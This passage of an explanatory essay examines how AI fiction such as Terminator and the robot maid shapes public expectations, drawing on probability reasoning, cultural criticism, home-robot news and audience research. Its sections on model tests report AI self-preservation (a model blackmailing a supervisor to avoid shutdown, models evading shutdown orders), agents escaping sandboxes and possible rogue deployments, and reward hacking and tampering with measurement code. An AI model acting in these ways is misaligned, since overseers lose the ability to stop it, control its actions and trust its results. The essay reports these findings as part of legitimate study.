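An agent with too many permissions and a slightly wrong goal can do harm without being conscious. Because Skynet becomes dangerous at the moment it becomes conscious, the film encourages people to watch for the wrong warning sign and to think a system is safe if it shows no trace of consciousness.

The androids have a similar effect. Skynet starts its war with missiles, before it has built any Terminators, but the films spend more time on the robots. A viewer who drew a lesson from the robots' scenes might support a ban on armed humanoid robots but see no problem in giving a program with no body control of the power grid.

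Skynet is also a single enemy with a name. The essay by skluug defends this as a fair picture of one scenario, in which one system quickly becomes strong enough to endanger humanity, but concedes that other researchers think different disasters are more likely. In one alternative, which skluug takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, people come to rely on many AI systems, the systems fail, and society breaks down, with no single system that people could shut down to stop it. A single villain also draws attention away from the people who sold, bought and approved the system, although *Terminator 2* gives them some of the blame.

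The Skynet story is least accurate about the war. Human guerrillas fight the machines on roughly equal terms and eventually win. A system much more intelligent than people would probably not give them that chance, and a weaker one would probably not get as far as a war. Skynet can seize the initiative from the world's armies and invent a time machine, yet it can't defeat survivors hiding in the ruins. As skluug concedes, the machines never do anything particularly clever, presumably because the plot needs people to have a chance. On this view the real risk would be "worse than Terminator", but that doesn't make the film accurate.

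### Why a detailed story feels likely

Film-makers choose events that are worth watching, which can distort viewers' sense of what is probable. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) calls this distortion good-story bias. He argues that if films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. Hardly anyone makes a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, because it would be dull to watch, but such an extinction may be much more probable than a war in which heroes fight off robot warriors.

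Bostrom presents the idea as a possibility and doesn't measure the effect. He also doesn't conclude that people worry too much. He thinks correcting for the bias would make exciting disasters seem less likely and dull ones more likely, and might even raise the estimated overall probability of disaster.

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes the mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from fiction. Yudkowsky doesn't think viewers believe the films are true, but people still ask, "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as though the war had happened on another planet and history might repeat itself.

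Part of the trouble is that a storyteller has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%. A label such as "Skynet" then covers all the details at once, so they seem to belong together. People who begin by debating whether the whole story will come true have skipped the harder work of finding out which possibilities deserve attention.

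The cost of the details is easy to calculate. Suppose that a story about AI contains these five claims, each with a 50% chance of coming true, and that none affects the others:

1. A government puts an AI system in charge of nuclear weapons.
2. The system acquires a goal that its makers didn't intend.
3. Its operators try to shut it down and fail.
4. It decides that everyone is its enemy.
5. It builds soldiers that look human.

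The chance that all five come true is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 32, about 3%. Each detail halves the probability, but it also makes the story easier to picture and seems to explain the detail before it. The full story can therefore feel more likely than the single claim that an AI system will acquire an unintended goal. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

In practice the details wouldn't be independent, because a system that has fought off its operators is more likely to see other people as enemies. If the first detail had a 50% chance of coming true, and each later one had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had come true, the whole story would have about a 20% chance. But a story can never be more probable than its least probable detail, so adding humanoid soldiers can only make it less likely.

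The same arithmetic applies to Carlsmith's argument, which also needs all six of its claims to be true. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 26% chance. Sceptics can therefore greatly weaken the argument by attacking a single claim, as Thorstad does.

However, the overall chance of disaster can be higher than the 3% chance of one detailed story. If there were ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, the total would be 30%. Yudkowsky and skluug disagree less than they seem to, since a film can resemble a real danger without being evidence that the danger exists.

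### What models have done against instructions

Better evidence comes from tests of real systems, and researchers have studied the shutdown step most closely. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to invented emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

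Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in between 88% and 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 always complied and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so some of the original behaviour may have come from unclear instructions. Thorstad also notes that nothing serious was at stake in the maths test.

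In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove some of this ambiguity. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents and developers at work and let seven models check a digital signature to confirm that each request was genuine. In 63,000 trials, the models mostly stopped. They didn't comply in 0.8% of responses on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, and that model's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5% without the signature check.

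The models' stated reasons have little in common with Skynet's. In some replies the models questioned whether the request was genuine, and in others they put the task first or noted that it was nearly finished. Many replies gave no reason. When an order to stop came with a warning about its budget, the model Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". None of the main categories of reasons concerned the model's own survival. This looks more like Omohundro's chess robot than a machine that fears for its life, although, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, stated reasons don't prove what caused the behaviour.

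They also found that a machine that obeys every order to stop is easy to sabotage, a problem *Terminator 2* never raises. When they hid fake shutdown requests in files the agents had to read and provided no signature check, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases.

Evaluators have also studied what agents do when nobody is trying to stop them. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, charts real incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and how deceptive it was. Some agents broke out of sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR judged that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without anyone's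 knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months. The assessment was not a full audit, because the companies could redact information or withdraw.

Anthropic's own assessments have become slightly less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company has since raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

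These findings give some support to two of the film's steps. Companies give agents valuable access because the agents are useful, and some models carry on after an order to stop. The findings also show models acquiring unexpected habits, but nothing like an awakening. The model in the blackmail test threatened one fictional supervisor who stood in its way, and neither the tests nor the company assessments describe a system that came to see people in general as enemies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the evidence as relating to particular abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, not as proof that current systems could cause a complete one.

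## What does the robot maid lead people to expect about obedience and safety?

Rosey would have stopped. When one of the Jetsons gives her an order, viewers expect her to follow it, and nobody has to prove to her that it is genuine. Many people find the idea appealing: when researchers ask students to imagine a good future with AI, some describe help with the chores. The appeal depends on four assumptions about the machine:

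- It understands what people mean, including the parts they don't say.
- It wants nothing for itself.
- It stays in its place, in the house and below the family.
- The family can dismiss it whenever they like.

A real machine can have some of these qualities and lack others. A robot vacuum has no desires and turns off at the press of a button, but it can't tell a lost earring from dirt. Summer Yue's email agent understood language far better, but she couldn't use her phone to stop it. Someone who has only seen all four qualities together, in one cheerful character, may assume that they can stop any machine that talks sensibly.

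A human manner can also mislead people about what a machine can do. Ed Finn recalls in ASU News that early advertisements showed Siri, Apple's voice assistant, having lifelike conversations with celebrities such as Samuel L. Jackson. Real conversations with Siri went less well, and Finn thinks people who treat it like a person miss its real abilities.

### Wives, servants and slaves

Some critics object to the job itself, before any question of safety. In *The Smart Wife* (2020), Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy examine robots and digital assistants, such as Siri and Amazon's Alexa, that do "wifework", the domestic duties that have traditionally fallen to wives. According to the Institute for Gender and the Economy's summary of the book, *Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy on The Smart Wife*, male-dominated industries have modelled these helpers on the nurturing, white, middle-class housewife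 of the 1950s, who keeps a spotless home.

In a review of Strengers and Kennedy's *The Smart Wife*, Maines compares the book to Judy Syfers's essay "I Want a Wife" (1971). Syfers listed everything a wife was supposed to do, from minding the children to providing sex, and asked who wouldn't want one. Men buy the electronic version more often than women, according to sales figures Paxling mentions in another review of the book. Strengers and Kennedy don't want to abolish the devices. Rottenberg reports that their main remedies include clear ethical guidelines for how companies design the devices and how the devices interact with people.

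The criticism fits voice assistants best, because their makers gave female names and voices to software that has no sex. It also bears somewhat on safety, because a docile, friendly voice is a design choice and isn't evidence of what the device records or who can listen.

Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, make a similar argument about race. They find that humanoid robots, stock pictures of AI and androids on screen mostly look White, and they offer three explanations. First, White designers may copy themselves. Second, White culture may associate intelligence, professional work and power with White people, and so imagine clever machines as White. Third, working-class women of colour do a disproportionate share of the work that gives richer people their leisure, and a White robot lets a White family imagine that leisure without them. They cite Jennifer Rhee's observation that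 advertisements for household robots show White women freed from housework and leave out the women of colour who do it, in their own homes and in other people's.

Cave and Dihal's evidence is strongest for the claim that people see race in machines. In one experiment they describe, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured pictures of the same robot to match different skin tones. Between 53% and 70% of participants assigned it the matching race, although they could answer that race did not apply. The claim about a wish to be rid of human servants comes from interpreting texts and images, and Cave and Dihal say it needs further investigation.

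Park, replying to Cave and Dihal's paper, asks for more attention to gender and to what the machines are for. Purpose matters because a robot in a different colour would still be a servant. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a dilemma that Cave and Dihal describe in a later paper: if every machine looks White, the stereotype continues, but a non-White machine that takes orders from a White owner recalls slavery.

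An article in The Conversation quotes a 1950s advertisement that promised "by 1965, slavery will be back", then reassured readers that it meant robots. The article argues that people regard servitude as incompatible with having a mind. If a company sells AI as both a mind and a servant, like the robot maid, customers will expect it to eventually want its freedom and revolt.

### Servants that people own

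Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, thinks it is a mistake to see a robot as a person at all. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), she explains that by "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people you own. She argues that servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person, so it would be wrong to let owners think their robot is a person.

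Her main concern is that if people can blame a robot for what it does, its maker and its operator can escape responsibility. She compares this to an unstaffed railway station, which works well until a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. She also worries that people will spend time on robots that they would otherwise spend on each other.

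Bryson therefore argues that builders should mass-produce robot bodies and back up each robot's memory elsewhere, so that nobody hesitates between saving a robot and saving a person from a burning building. Builders should also avoid giving robots a human shape where they can. Owners should have access to the robot's programming as well as its friendlier interface, which would help them think of it as a machine.

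Bryson (2015) says in *Clones should not be slaves* that she stopped using the slogan in talks because nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history. She also makes an exception for the robots of *R.U.R.*, which she considers modified clones. She argues that owning them would be wrong, so nobody should make them.

This answers part of the earlier criticism, because a household machine with no face, sex or race would carry over fewer ideas about who ought to serve whom. It doesn't address Bales's argument in *Against Willing Servitude*. Bales points out that some prominent theories trace consciousness to certain kinds of information processing, which future AI systems might be capable of. If such systems had moral status, Bales argues, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy, even if they were content. Bryson would reply that nobody should build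 them, but that advice is good only if builders can tell beforehand that a system would have moral status.

Bryson's argument also leaves a gap on safety. She writes that people determine a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it learns. In Princeton CITP's *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, she uses the same point to argue that phrases like "killer robots" protect the people who are responsible. This is persuasive as a claim about blame, but a company can be entirely responsible for a machine's goals and still have given it the wrong ones.

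### The servants who would not leave

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, is about robots whose goal sounds beyond criticism. Its hero, Underhill, sells household androids in a small town. They are poor servants. His own clears an untouched dinner off the table, but it stops when he tells it to, slowly and in the right pitch, and he can then make it set the table again.

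Then a rival opens a shop. Its robots, the humanoids, are small, graceful and black, and they exist "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Their brochure shows a blonde woman relaxing while a humanoid kneels to serve her. Cave and Dihal's dilemma is about this kind of scene.

The humanoids never threaten anybody. They offer every home a free trial. One of them calls at Underhill's office and asks him to sign over his property in exchange for service. He protests that he would rather run his own business and look after himself. The humanoid answers that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, their rule that they must serve people. Later that day one of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him that he needn't work any more. The bank refuses Underhill another loan. When he drives distractedly through cross traffic, a humanoid standing in for the police tells him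 that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

Soon the humanoids forbid people to do anything that carries a risk, and they operate on the brains of those who resist. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be their inventor. His earlier discovery had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he built machines that would protect people and that nobody, including him, could tamper with. The two men try to disable the system from a distance and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge and then, according to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, explain that a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their creator. Underhill goes home to sit with folded hands, because there is nothing left for him to do.

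The humanoids do all that a customer could want from a maid, but the customer can't dismiss them. They promise to obey and to protect, and when the two conflict, they put protection first, much as the First Law outranks the Second in Asimov's stories. The clumsy android that breaks the crockery is safer than they are because its owner can overrule it.

Williamson gives his robots impossible powers, but a much weaker machine could make the same mistake. Suppose a family buys a care robot for a man of 85 and judges it by how often he falls. He likes to walk to the shop, even when the pavement is icy. If the robot hides his shoes to keep him indoors, it will score very well on that measure, and his children may be delighted with it. Williamson later traced the feeling behind the story to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was so afraid of the dangers around them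 that she kept him in a crib for too long.

### The cat and the off switch

The humanoids know exactly what Underhill wants and override it. In a 2017 TED talk, Stuart Russell described a household robot that doesn't know what its owner wants. It has to feed hungry children while their parent is stuck at work, and the fridge is empty. The robot cooks the cat because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. Russell joked that a single headline about such an incident would finish the domestic robot industry.

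The robot maid is obedient, but it can still cause harm. People leave most of what they want out of their instructions because other people already know it. Parents don't tell a babysitter not to cook the cat, for example. A machine that fills these gaps badly can do harm by carrying out an order.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from what people do. He and three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, worked out one consequence in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose the robot thinks its dinner plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 points to the family and a 10% chance of being a disaster worth minus 50. If it goes ahead, it can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. If it asks first, and the parents would approve a good plan and veto a bad one, it can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 points, so it does better by letting them stop it.

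The advantage disappears when the robot is certain that it is right, because then it expects 10 points either way. It also shrinks if the parents don't pick up the phone, or if they are poor judges of the plan. The result is a good reason to prefer a hesitant robot, but engineers still have to build one whose uncertainty is realistic.

The cat example is dated because language models have learned from text about family life that people don't eat their pets, and engineers now use such models to run robots. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes how Astra, an OpenAI model not designed for the physical world, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. Gross ignorance of what people value is therefore a smaller problem than it was in 2017. But an agent can still act against people's wishes even when it has learned what they are, as Yue found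 when her agent kept deleting.

### Ten messes and one camera

In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues had already used a cleaning robot to explain how a machine can go wrong without malice. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going round it takes longer.
- **Reward hacking.** It finds a way to score well without doing the job.
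- **Oversight.** It can't ask about every object, so it has to learn from a little feedback that sweet wrappers are rubbish and phones aren't.
- **Exploration.** It should try new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **New surroundings.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Reward hacking is the hardest of these to reconcile with the image of the maid. Suppose a room contains ten messes, and the robot gets one point for each mess it no longer sees. If it cleans nine and can't remove the last, it earns 9 points, but if it covers its camera instead, it sees no messes and earns 10. A system that learns by trying things and repeating whatever scores best will end up covering the camera.

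The designer could subtract 5 points for covering the camera, so that the trick scores only 5 and honest cleaning scores 9. But the robot can still score 10 by turning to face the wall, which carries no penalty. If the designer instead rewards each mess cleaned, the robot might tip over a plant pot to have something to clean. Amodei and colleagues mention that possibility, and another in which the designer measures work by how much bleach the robot uses, and the robot pours bleach down the drain.

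A human maid who put a bag over her head and announced that the house was clean would be joking or insolent, but a robot that does this is faithfully following its score, which is only a stand-in for what the owner wants. So even if the robot wants nothing for itself, as people assume, that gives much less protection than it seems to.

Something very like the covered camera happened within a year. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people short clips of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object, asked which attempt looked better, and used the answers to train the hand. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Far more capable systems have since behaved similarly. In 2025, METR reported that when it asked OpenAI's o3 to make programs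 run faster, the model sometimes tampered with the code that measured its results.

These cases come from simulations and software, where a system can easily try a trick thousands of times. A robot in a real kitchen gets far fewer attempts. But robot makers also train robots in simulation because it is much faster, and what a robot learns there can carry over to a real home.

### Home robots in late 2026

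Two American companies offer something close to a robot maid. 1X has taken orders since October 2025 for NEO, a humanoid with a soft body in a knitted suit. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* lists the prices. Tau Robotics rents out cleaning robots by the hour in a San Francisco trial, described in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Tau dresses the robots in black uniforms and gives them names such as Chelsea and Elon, roughly the opposite of what Bryson recommended.

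| | NEO | Tau's cleaning robots |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20,000, or $499 a month | $30 an hour according to CBS News, $60 according to Hindustan Times |
| Chores on offer | Folding laundry, unloading the dishwasher, watering plants | Vacuuming, cleaning counters, taking out the rubbish |
| Remote human operation | The owner books a 1X employee for chores the robot can't do | Technicians supervise the robots and step in when they get stuck |
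| Where | United States first; elsewhere from 2027 at the earliest | Up to 1,000 San Francisco households, by invitation |

A Wall Street Journal reporter watched NEO do chores in 2025, and Fortune (2025) notes that the robot did none of them autonomously. It took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. A person in a virtual reality headset steered it throughout, so better AI alone would not have fixed the clumsiness.

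NEO could do only basic tasks on its own, such as opening a door, and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that anything longer than 30 seconds was probably too much. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, has promised that it will do most chores by itself in 2026, though not very well at first. In July, Vargas (2026) reported in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO had new hands that could sense touch and control their grip, but still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Tau's robots can't climb stairs, and people mostly decide where the robots vacuum.

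Research robots do somewhat better. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, an assessment from early 2026, puts laundry folding and tidying closest to real use, because robots have done both in homes they had never seen. The robots are two to ten times slower than people, but that hardly matters if the owner is out. Cooking is furthest from real use. No robot had attempted a complete recipe for pasta or salad, and 1X blocks cooking on NEO at first.

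Epoch AI estimates that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. But if a robot does ten chores a day and each independently has a 90% chance of going right, the chance of a day without a failure is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Rosey's owners would not have accepted a robot maid that failed at something on most days.

Few humanoids do housework. Manufacturers shipped almost 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and 69% went to research and education, shows or government data collection, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026). But prices are falling fast. Hindustan Times reports that the average humanoid from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, cost 72% less in 2025 than in 2023.

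The image of the robot maid prepares people least for the remote operators. A family may buy the robot partly to avoid having a stranger in the house, but a stranger may still look around it through the robot's cameras, from about adult eye height. 1X requires the owner to schedule each session and let the employee in, lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control, and the company promises to blur people in the picture. Owners can also put rooms off limits, but the robot won't clean those rooms, and in the others the operator can still see private things such as letters on the kitchen table.

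The arrangement also complicates Cave and Dihal's argument about unseen servants. For now, the robot moves some of the domestic worker's job to an employee in a headset, whose movements also serve as training data for the machine. A San Francisco startup called Asimov collects data more directly by sending human cleaners wearing sensors to people's homes, with the first three hours free.

The physical dangers of humanoid robots are more ordinary than those in Williamson's fiction. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look, can fall, and may thrash about and hit someone as they try to get up. He wouldn't want one near a baby. Tau relies on its technicians to keep robots and people apart, and they can put a robot into a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor. The company's head, Alexander Koch, expects to phase the technicians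 out around 2028 or 2029, after which someone in the house will need a way to put the robot into safety mode.

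## How do people use films when they imagine the future of AI?

Few people have shared a home with a humanoid robot, and nobody has lived through a machine uprising. People who imagine either need another source of ideas, and films are an obvious one. Researchers have described several ways a story might affect what people believe. Years of viewing might slowly change how someone sees the world, or a person might use a film's name to express a worry that came from somewhere else.

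### Years of viewing, or one gripping film

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a medium's recurring portrayals shifts people's beliefs about the real world. George Gerbner and colleagues, who developed it for television, describe their method in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). They catalogue what programmes repeatedly show, then ask people about the real world without mentioning television, and compare the answers of heavy viewers with those of light viewers from similar backgrounds. If 40% of the light viewers and 50% of the heavy viewers expected machines to turn on people, the gap of ten percentage points would be the "cultivation differential".

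A single film can't test cultivation theory, because the theory concerns everything people watch over many years. It predicts that people who have seen many stories about hostile machines will have different expectations of AI from otherwise similar people who have seen few. Survey researchers have looked for such differences, with mixed results.

Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret, because people who already worry about AI may choose to watch films about it. Gerbner and colleagues call it misleading to ask whether the viewing or the attitude came first, since people grow up with television and there is no earlier period to compare. That is a fair point about childhood, but someone who blames *The Terminator* for public fear is claiming that the film came before the fear.

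Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, could change a viewer's beliefs in a single evening. Psychologists think it weakens the urge to argue. A viewer who is anxious about whether Sarah Connor will escape has little attention left for whether a defence computer could become self-aware. If this is right, the most absorbed viewers should raise the fewest objections and leave with beliefs closest to the plot. If they loved the chase but still dismissed the premise, that would count against the idea. It is also hard to tell whether the absorption or the belief came first, because a person who already finds the premise plausible may become absorbed more easily.

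### What comes to mind first

People tend to judge an event more likely when examples of it come to mind easily. After news of a plane crash, for example, flying can feel more dangerous to travellers who have learned nothing new about their own flight. Films could make a robot war seem more likely in the same way, which is one way Bostrom's good-story bias might work. *Learning From Fiction* (2009) draws on psychological research to discuss how fiction may affect which developments people think most likely and how they weigh the risks. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who find a robot war easier to imagine also think it more likely. If people can describe one in detail and still think it very unlikely, films have helped them imagine it without doing much to make them expect it.

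A mental model is a person's idea of what a thing is, how it works and what it will do. Someone who has watched many silver, humanlike robots attack people may come to associate that appearance with violence. A silver robot folding towels could then make them uneasy. Evidence for this route would be that people with different viewing histories describe real robots differently, and treat them differently as a result.

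*Optimus Primed* (2020) surveyed 410 American adults, who first explained what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works, and then named robot characters from memory. This order made the characters less likely to influence the explanations. People often named R2-D2, the Terminator and WALL-E, but their explanations were much more prosaic. About 79% described robots in relation to human beings, 78% mentioned performing tasks and 72% mentioned programming. None of the six main groups of ideas concerned violence or rebellion, although the questions didn't ask what robots might do to people.

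The number of characters people could name predicted neither their ideas about robots nor their opinion of a real humanoid in a video. This seems to count against a simple effect of remembered films, but the published statistics imply that these two tests covered only 49 people, too few to rule out a modest effect. In another test of about 400 people, those who remembered the characters as good and felt sympathy for them were slightly more inclined to trust the real robot and to accept an invitation to work with it. They may just be people who like both fictional and real robots. Stein and Banks found in an experiment that encountering humanoid robots in media changed people's mental models slightly and left many of their beliefs intact.

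Skynet acts on its own and is conscious, but a machine could have either quality without the other. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 people that separated two similar qualities. Participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Autonomy made AI seem more threatening than sentience did. But reading that an AI was sentient also led people to see it as more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience. Viewers of *Terminator 2* may make the same inference when they hear that Skynet has become self-aware, though the participants read short descriptions and didn't watch films.

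### Fiction as shorthand

People may also say "Skynet" as shorthand for a worry they got elsewhere. If fiction mostly works this way, people should be able to explain their worries without mentioning the story, and they should use the same story to argue for opposite conclusions. This view would be weaker if people repeated plot details as facts and had no other grounds for their fear.

In *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) looked for both patterns in 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology, which uses extremely small structures and devices. In total, participants named more than 40 books and films they thought relevant.

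Some participants used fiction to make fears look silly. To one, the phrase "Franken foods" suggested monster carrots chasing people down the street, which made the case against GM crops seem ridiculous. Another had heard snippets of a novel in which dangerous nanobots, or microscopic robots, struggled to get into a car, and she wondered why they didn't go through the keyhole. Her reaction shows how readily people argue with a plot when they aren't absorbed in it. It doesn't refute narrative transportation, because a few snippets are hardly enough to absorb someone in a story.

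The only group with strong reservations about nanotechnology was made up of Muslim women. They mentioned science fiction in which machines identify people on sight, and immediately connected it with the suspicion and new laws that Muslims faced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They used fiction to picture a danger that they feared because of their own experience.

One of the 20 groups did take its facts from films. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and guessed that it involved the stems of plants. They assumed that a human clone would be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and blink at the same moment. When the researcher explained the science, they decided that films had misled them and asked scientists to educate people like them.

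The groups worried least about nanotechnology, which they connected most closely with science fiction, and most about GM crops, for which they could barely think of a story. When pressed, people in three of the groups suggested *Jack and the Beanstalk*. GM crops bothered them because of the power of large companies, the safety of their food and the feeling that nobody had asked them. This is strong evidence that fiction doesn't automatically produce fear, but the comparison wasn't controlled. The three technologies also differed in their news coverage, and much of the fiction about nanotechnology was hopeful.

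In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on fictional AI and robots, Pintér (2026) recounts Kitzinger's argument that scientists blame science fiction for public fears so that they can dismiss those fears without a debate. Journalists use the name Skynet both as a label for the threat from advanced AI and to mock people who believe the hype, according to Goode (2018) in *Life, but not as we know it*. Goode still defends vivid stories because they give people a way into a debate that is otherwise abstract and technical.

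### Sixty students in Budapest

The British groups didn't discuss AI, but it was the main subject of *Envisioning AI futures* by Vicsek and Pinter (2026). They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, in two waves of 30. The first wave ran from October 2021 to April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the second from October 2024 to February 2025. None of the students was taking a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or working in IT. Only 15 said they liked science fiction.

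The interviews lasted between 30 and 60 minutes. The interviewer first asked each student what AI and robots brought to mind, then invited them to imagine a bad and a good long-term future involving these technologies, however unlikely. In a separate part, the student said what they actually expected to happen. This separation is the study's most useful feature, because a person can vividly picture an event without believing it will happen.

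Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up themselves. In roughly a third of the interviews, students used a well-known title as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would understand the reference. When asked about a bad distant future, one student answered, "Like the Matrix!"

The seven were not necessarily wrong about themselves. A student can mention the Terminator as an example of what won't happen, and a request for a very bad future with robots in it is likely to produce a film plot. The count of 50 is good evidence that films come to mind easily, but much weaker evidence that they changed anyone's opinion.

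The students' own accounts are not conclusive either. Most said science fiction had influenced them, but most people in the Hughes and Kitzinger groups thought they were immune and that children or less mature viewers might be more easily swayed. People may be less willing to admit being gullible in front of a group than in a private interview.

Some students knew the stories without having seen the films. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another never watched science fiction but had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and from jokes on the internet. This is a problem for cultivation research, which compares heavy and light viewers. If everyone picks up a story from jokes, both groups may end up with the same beliefs, and the comparison will show no difference even though the films have influenced both.

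Researchers can measure exposure to social media instead. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) combined results from 66 samples and found an average effect size of 0.123 for the link between social media use and various attitudes and beliefs. If this is read as a correlation, social media use would account for about 1.5% of the differences between people in those attitudes and beliefs (0.123² ≈ 0.015). The link was stronger for exposure to particular kinds of content than for social media use in general. Seeing Terminator jokes often might therefore matter more than hours spent online, but the analysis covered too wide a range of subjects to be more than a rough guide for AI.

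### The imagination gap

When the students imagined a bad future, they described scenes. One pictured everything in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, perhaps followed by a robot dictatorship, with the survivors living in smaller civilisations. He said this probably came from a film, but he didn't know the title. Another feared an extreme version of the ease a robot maid promises, in which robots would do everything and people would sit at home feeling useless, as in *WALL-E*.

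The students mostly described good futures in short lists, such as better healthcare, better education and more security in every country. By far the most common theme was an easier life. One student started from the robot vacuum and imagined a whole house that ran automatically and obeyed spoken commands. Another wanted robots to wash the dishes, cook and clean. Rosey, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*, does these chores, but the few hopeful examples from fiction that Vicsek and Pinter list are *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. The students seem to have got the idea of a robot maid from household gadgets rather than from *The Jetsons*.

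The imagination gap is the finding that people describe bad AI futures more easily and vividly than good ones. More than half of the students in Vicsek and Pinter's study said the bad future was easier to talk about. Fewer said the good one was, but some of them explained that they wanted it to happen or were trying to stay optimistic. Vicsek and Pinter compared the students' answers with how fully they had described each future, and suspect that some of the answers favoring the good future were wishful thinking.

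They attribute the gap to a shortage of hopeful stories. They follow the sociologist William Gamson, who treated media content as material that people select and use in conversation, alongside personal experience and what they hear from others. Students can borrow plots, turning points and villains from films to describe a disaster, but they have far less to borrow when describing a good society in 2100.

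This is plausible, but the interviews can't separate it from another explanation. One student observed that a future in which everyone is happy has less potential for drama. Good futures may be hard to describe for the same reason they are hard to film, in which case the lack of hopeful films would be a symptom of the gap as well as a cause. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could give some people detailed, hopeful stories and check whether they then described good futures of their own more fully.

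People can also find hope in frightening films. Some of the students borrowed from the idyllic opening scenes, before the trouble starts. In one of the British focus groups, a young woman described *I, Robot*, in which robots turn on people, and said she liked that the cars parked themselves. Other participants pointed out that *Star Trek* had featured mobile phones long before anyone owned one. In those groups, people more often called the hopes in science fiction realistic and the fears fanciful.

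Vicsek and Pinter think the gap matters politically, because people who can't describe a future they want can only react to the ones they fear. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. For example, a group might imagine a town where nobody has to give up work to care for an elderly parent, and ask what robots, wages and laws that would take. They add that groups should not assume everyone wants the same future, since a vision presented as good for humanity may mostly suit rich countries or technology companies.

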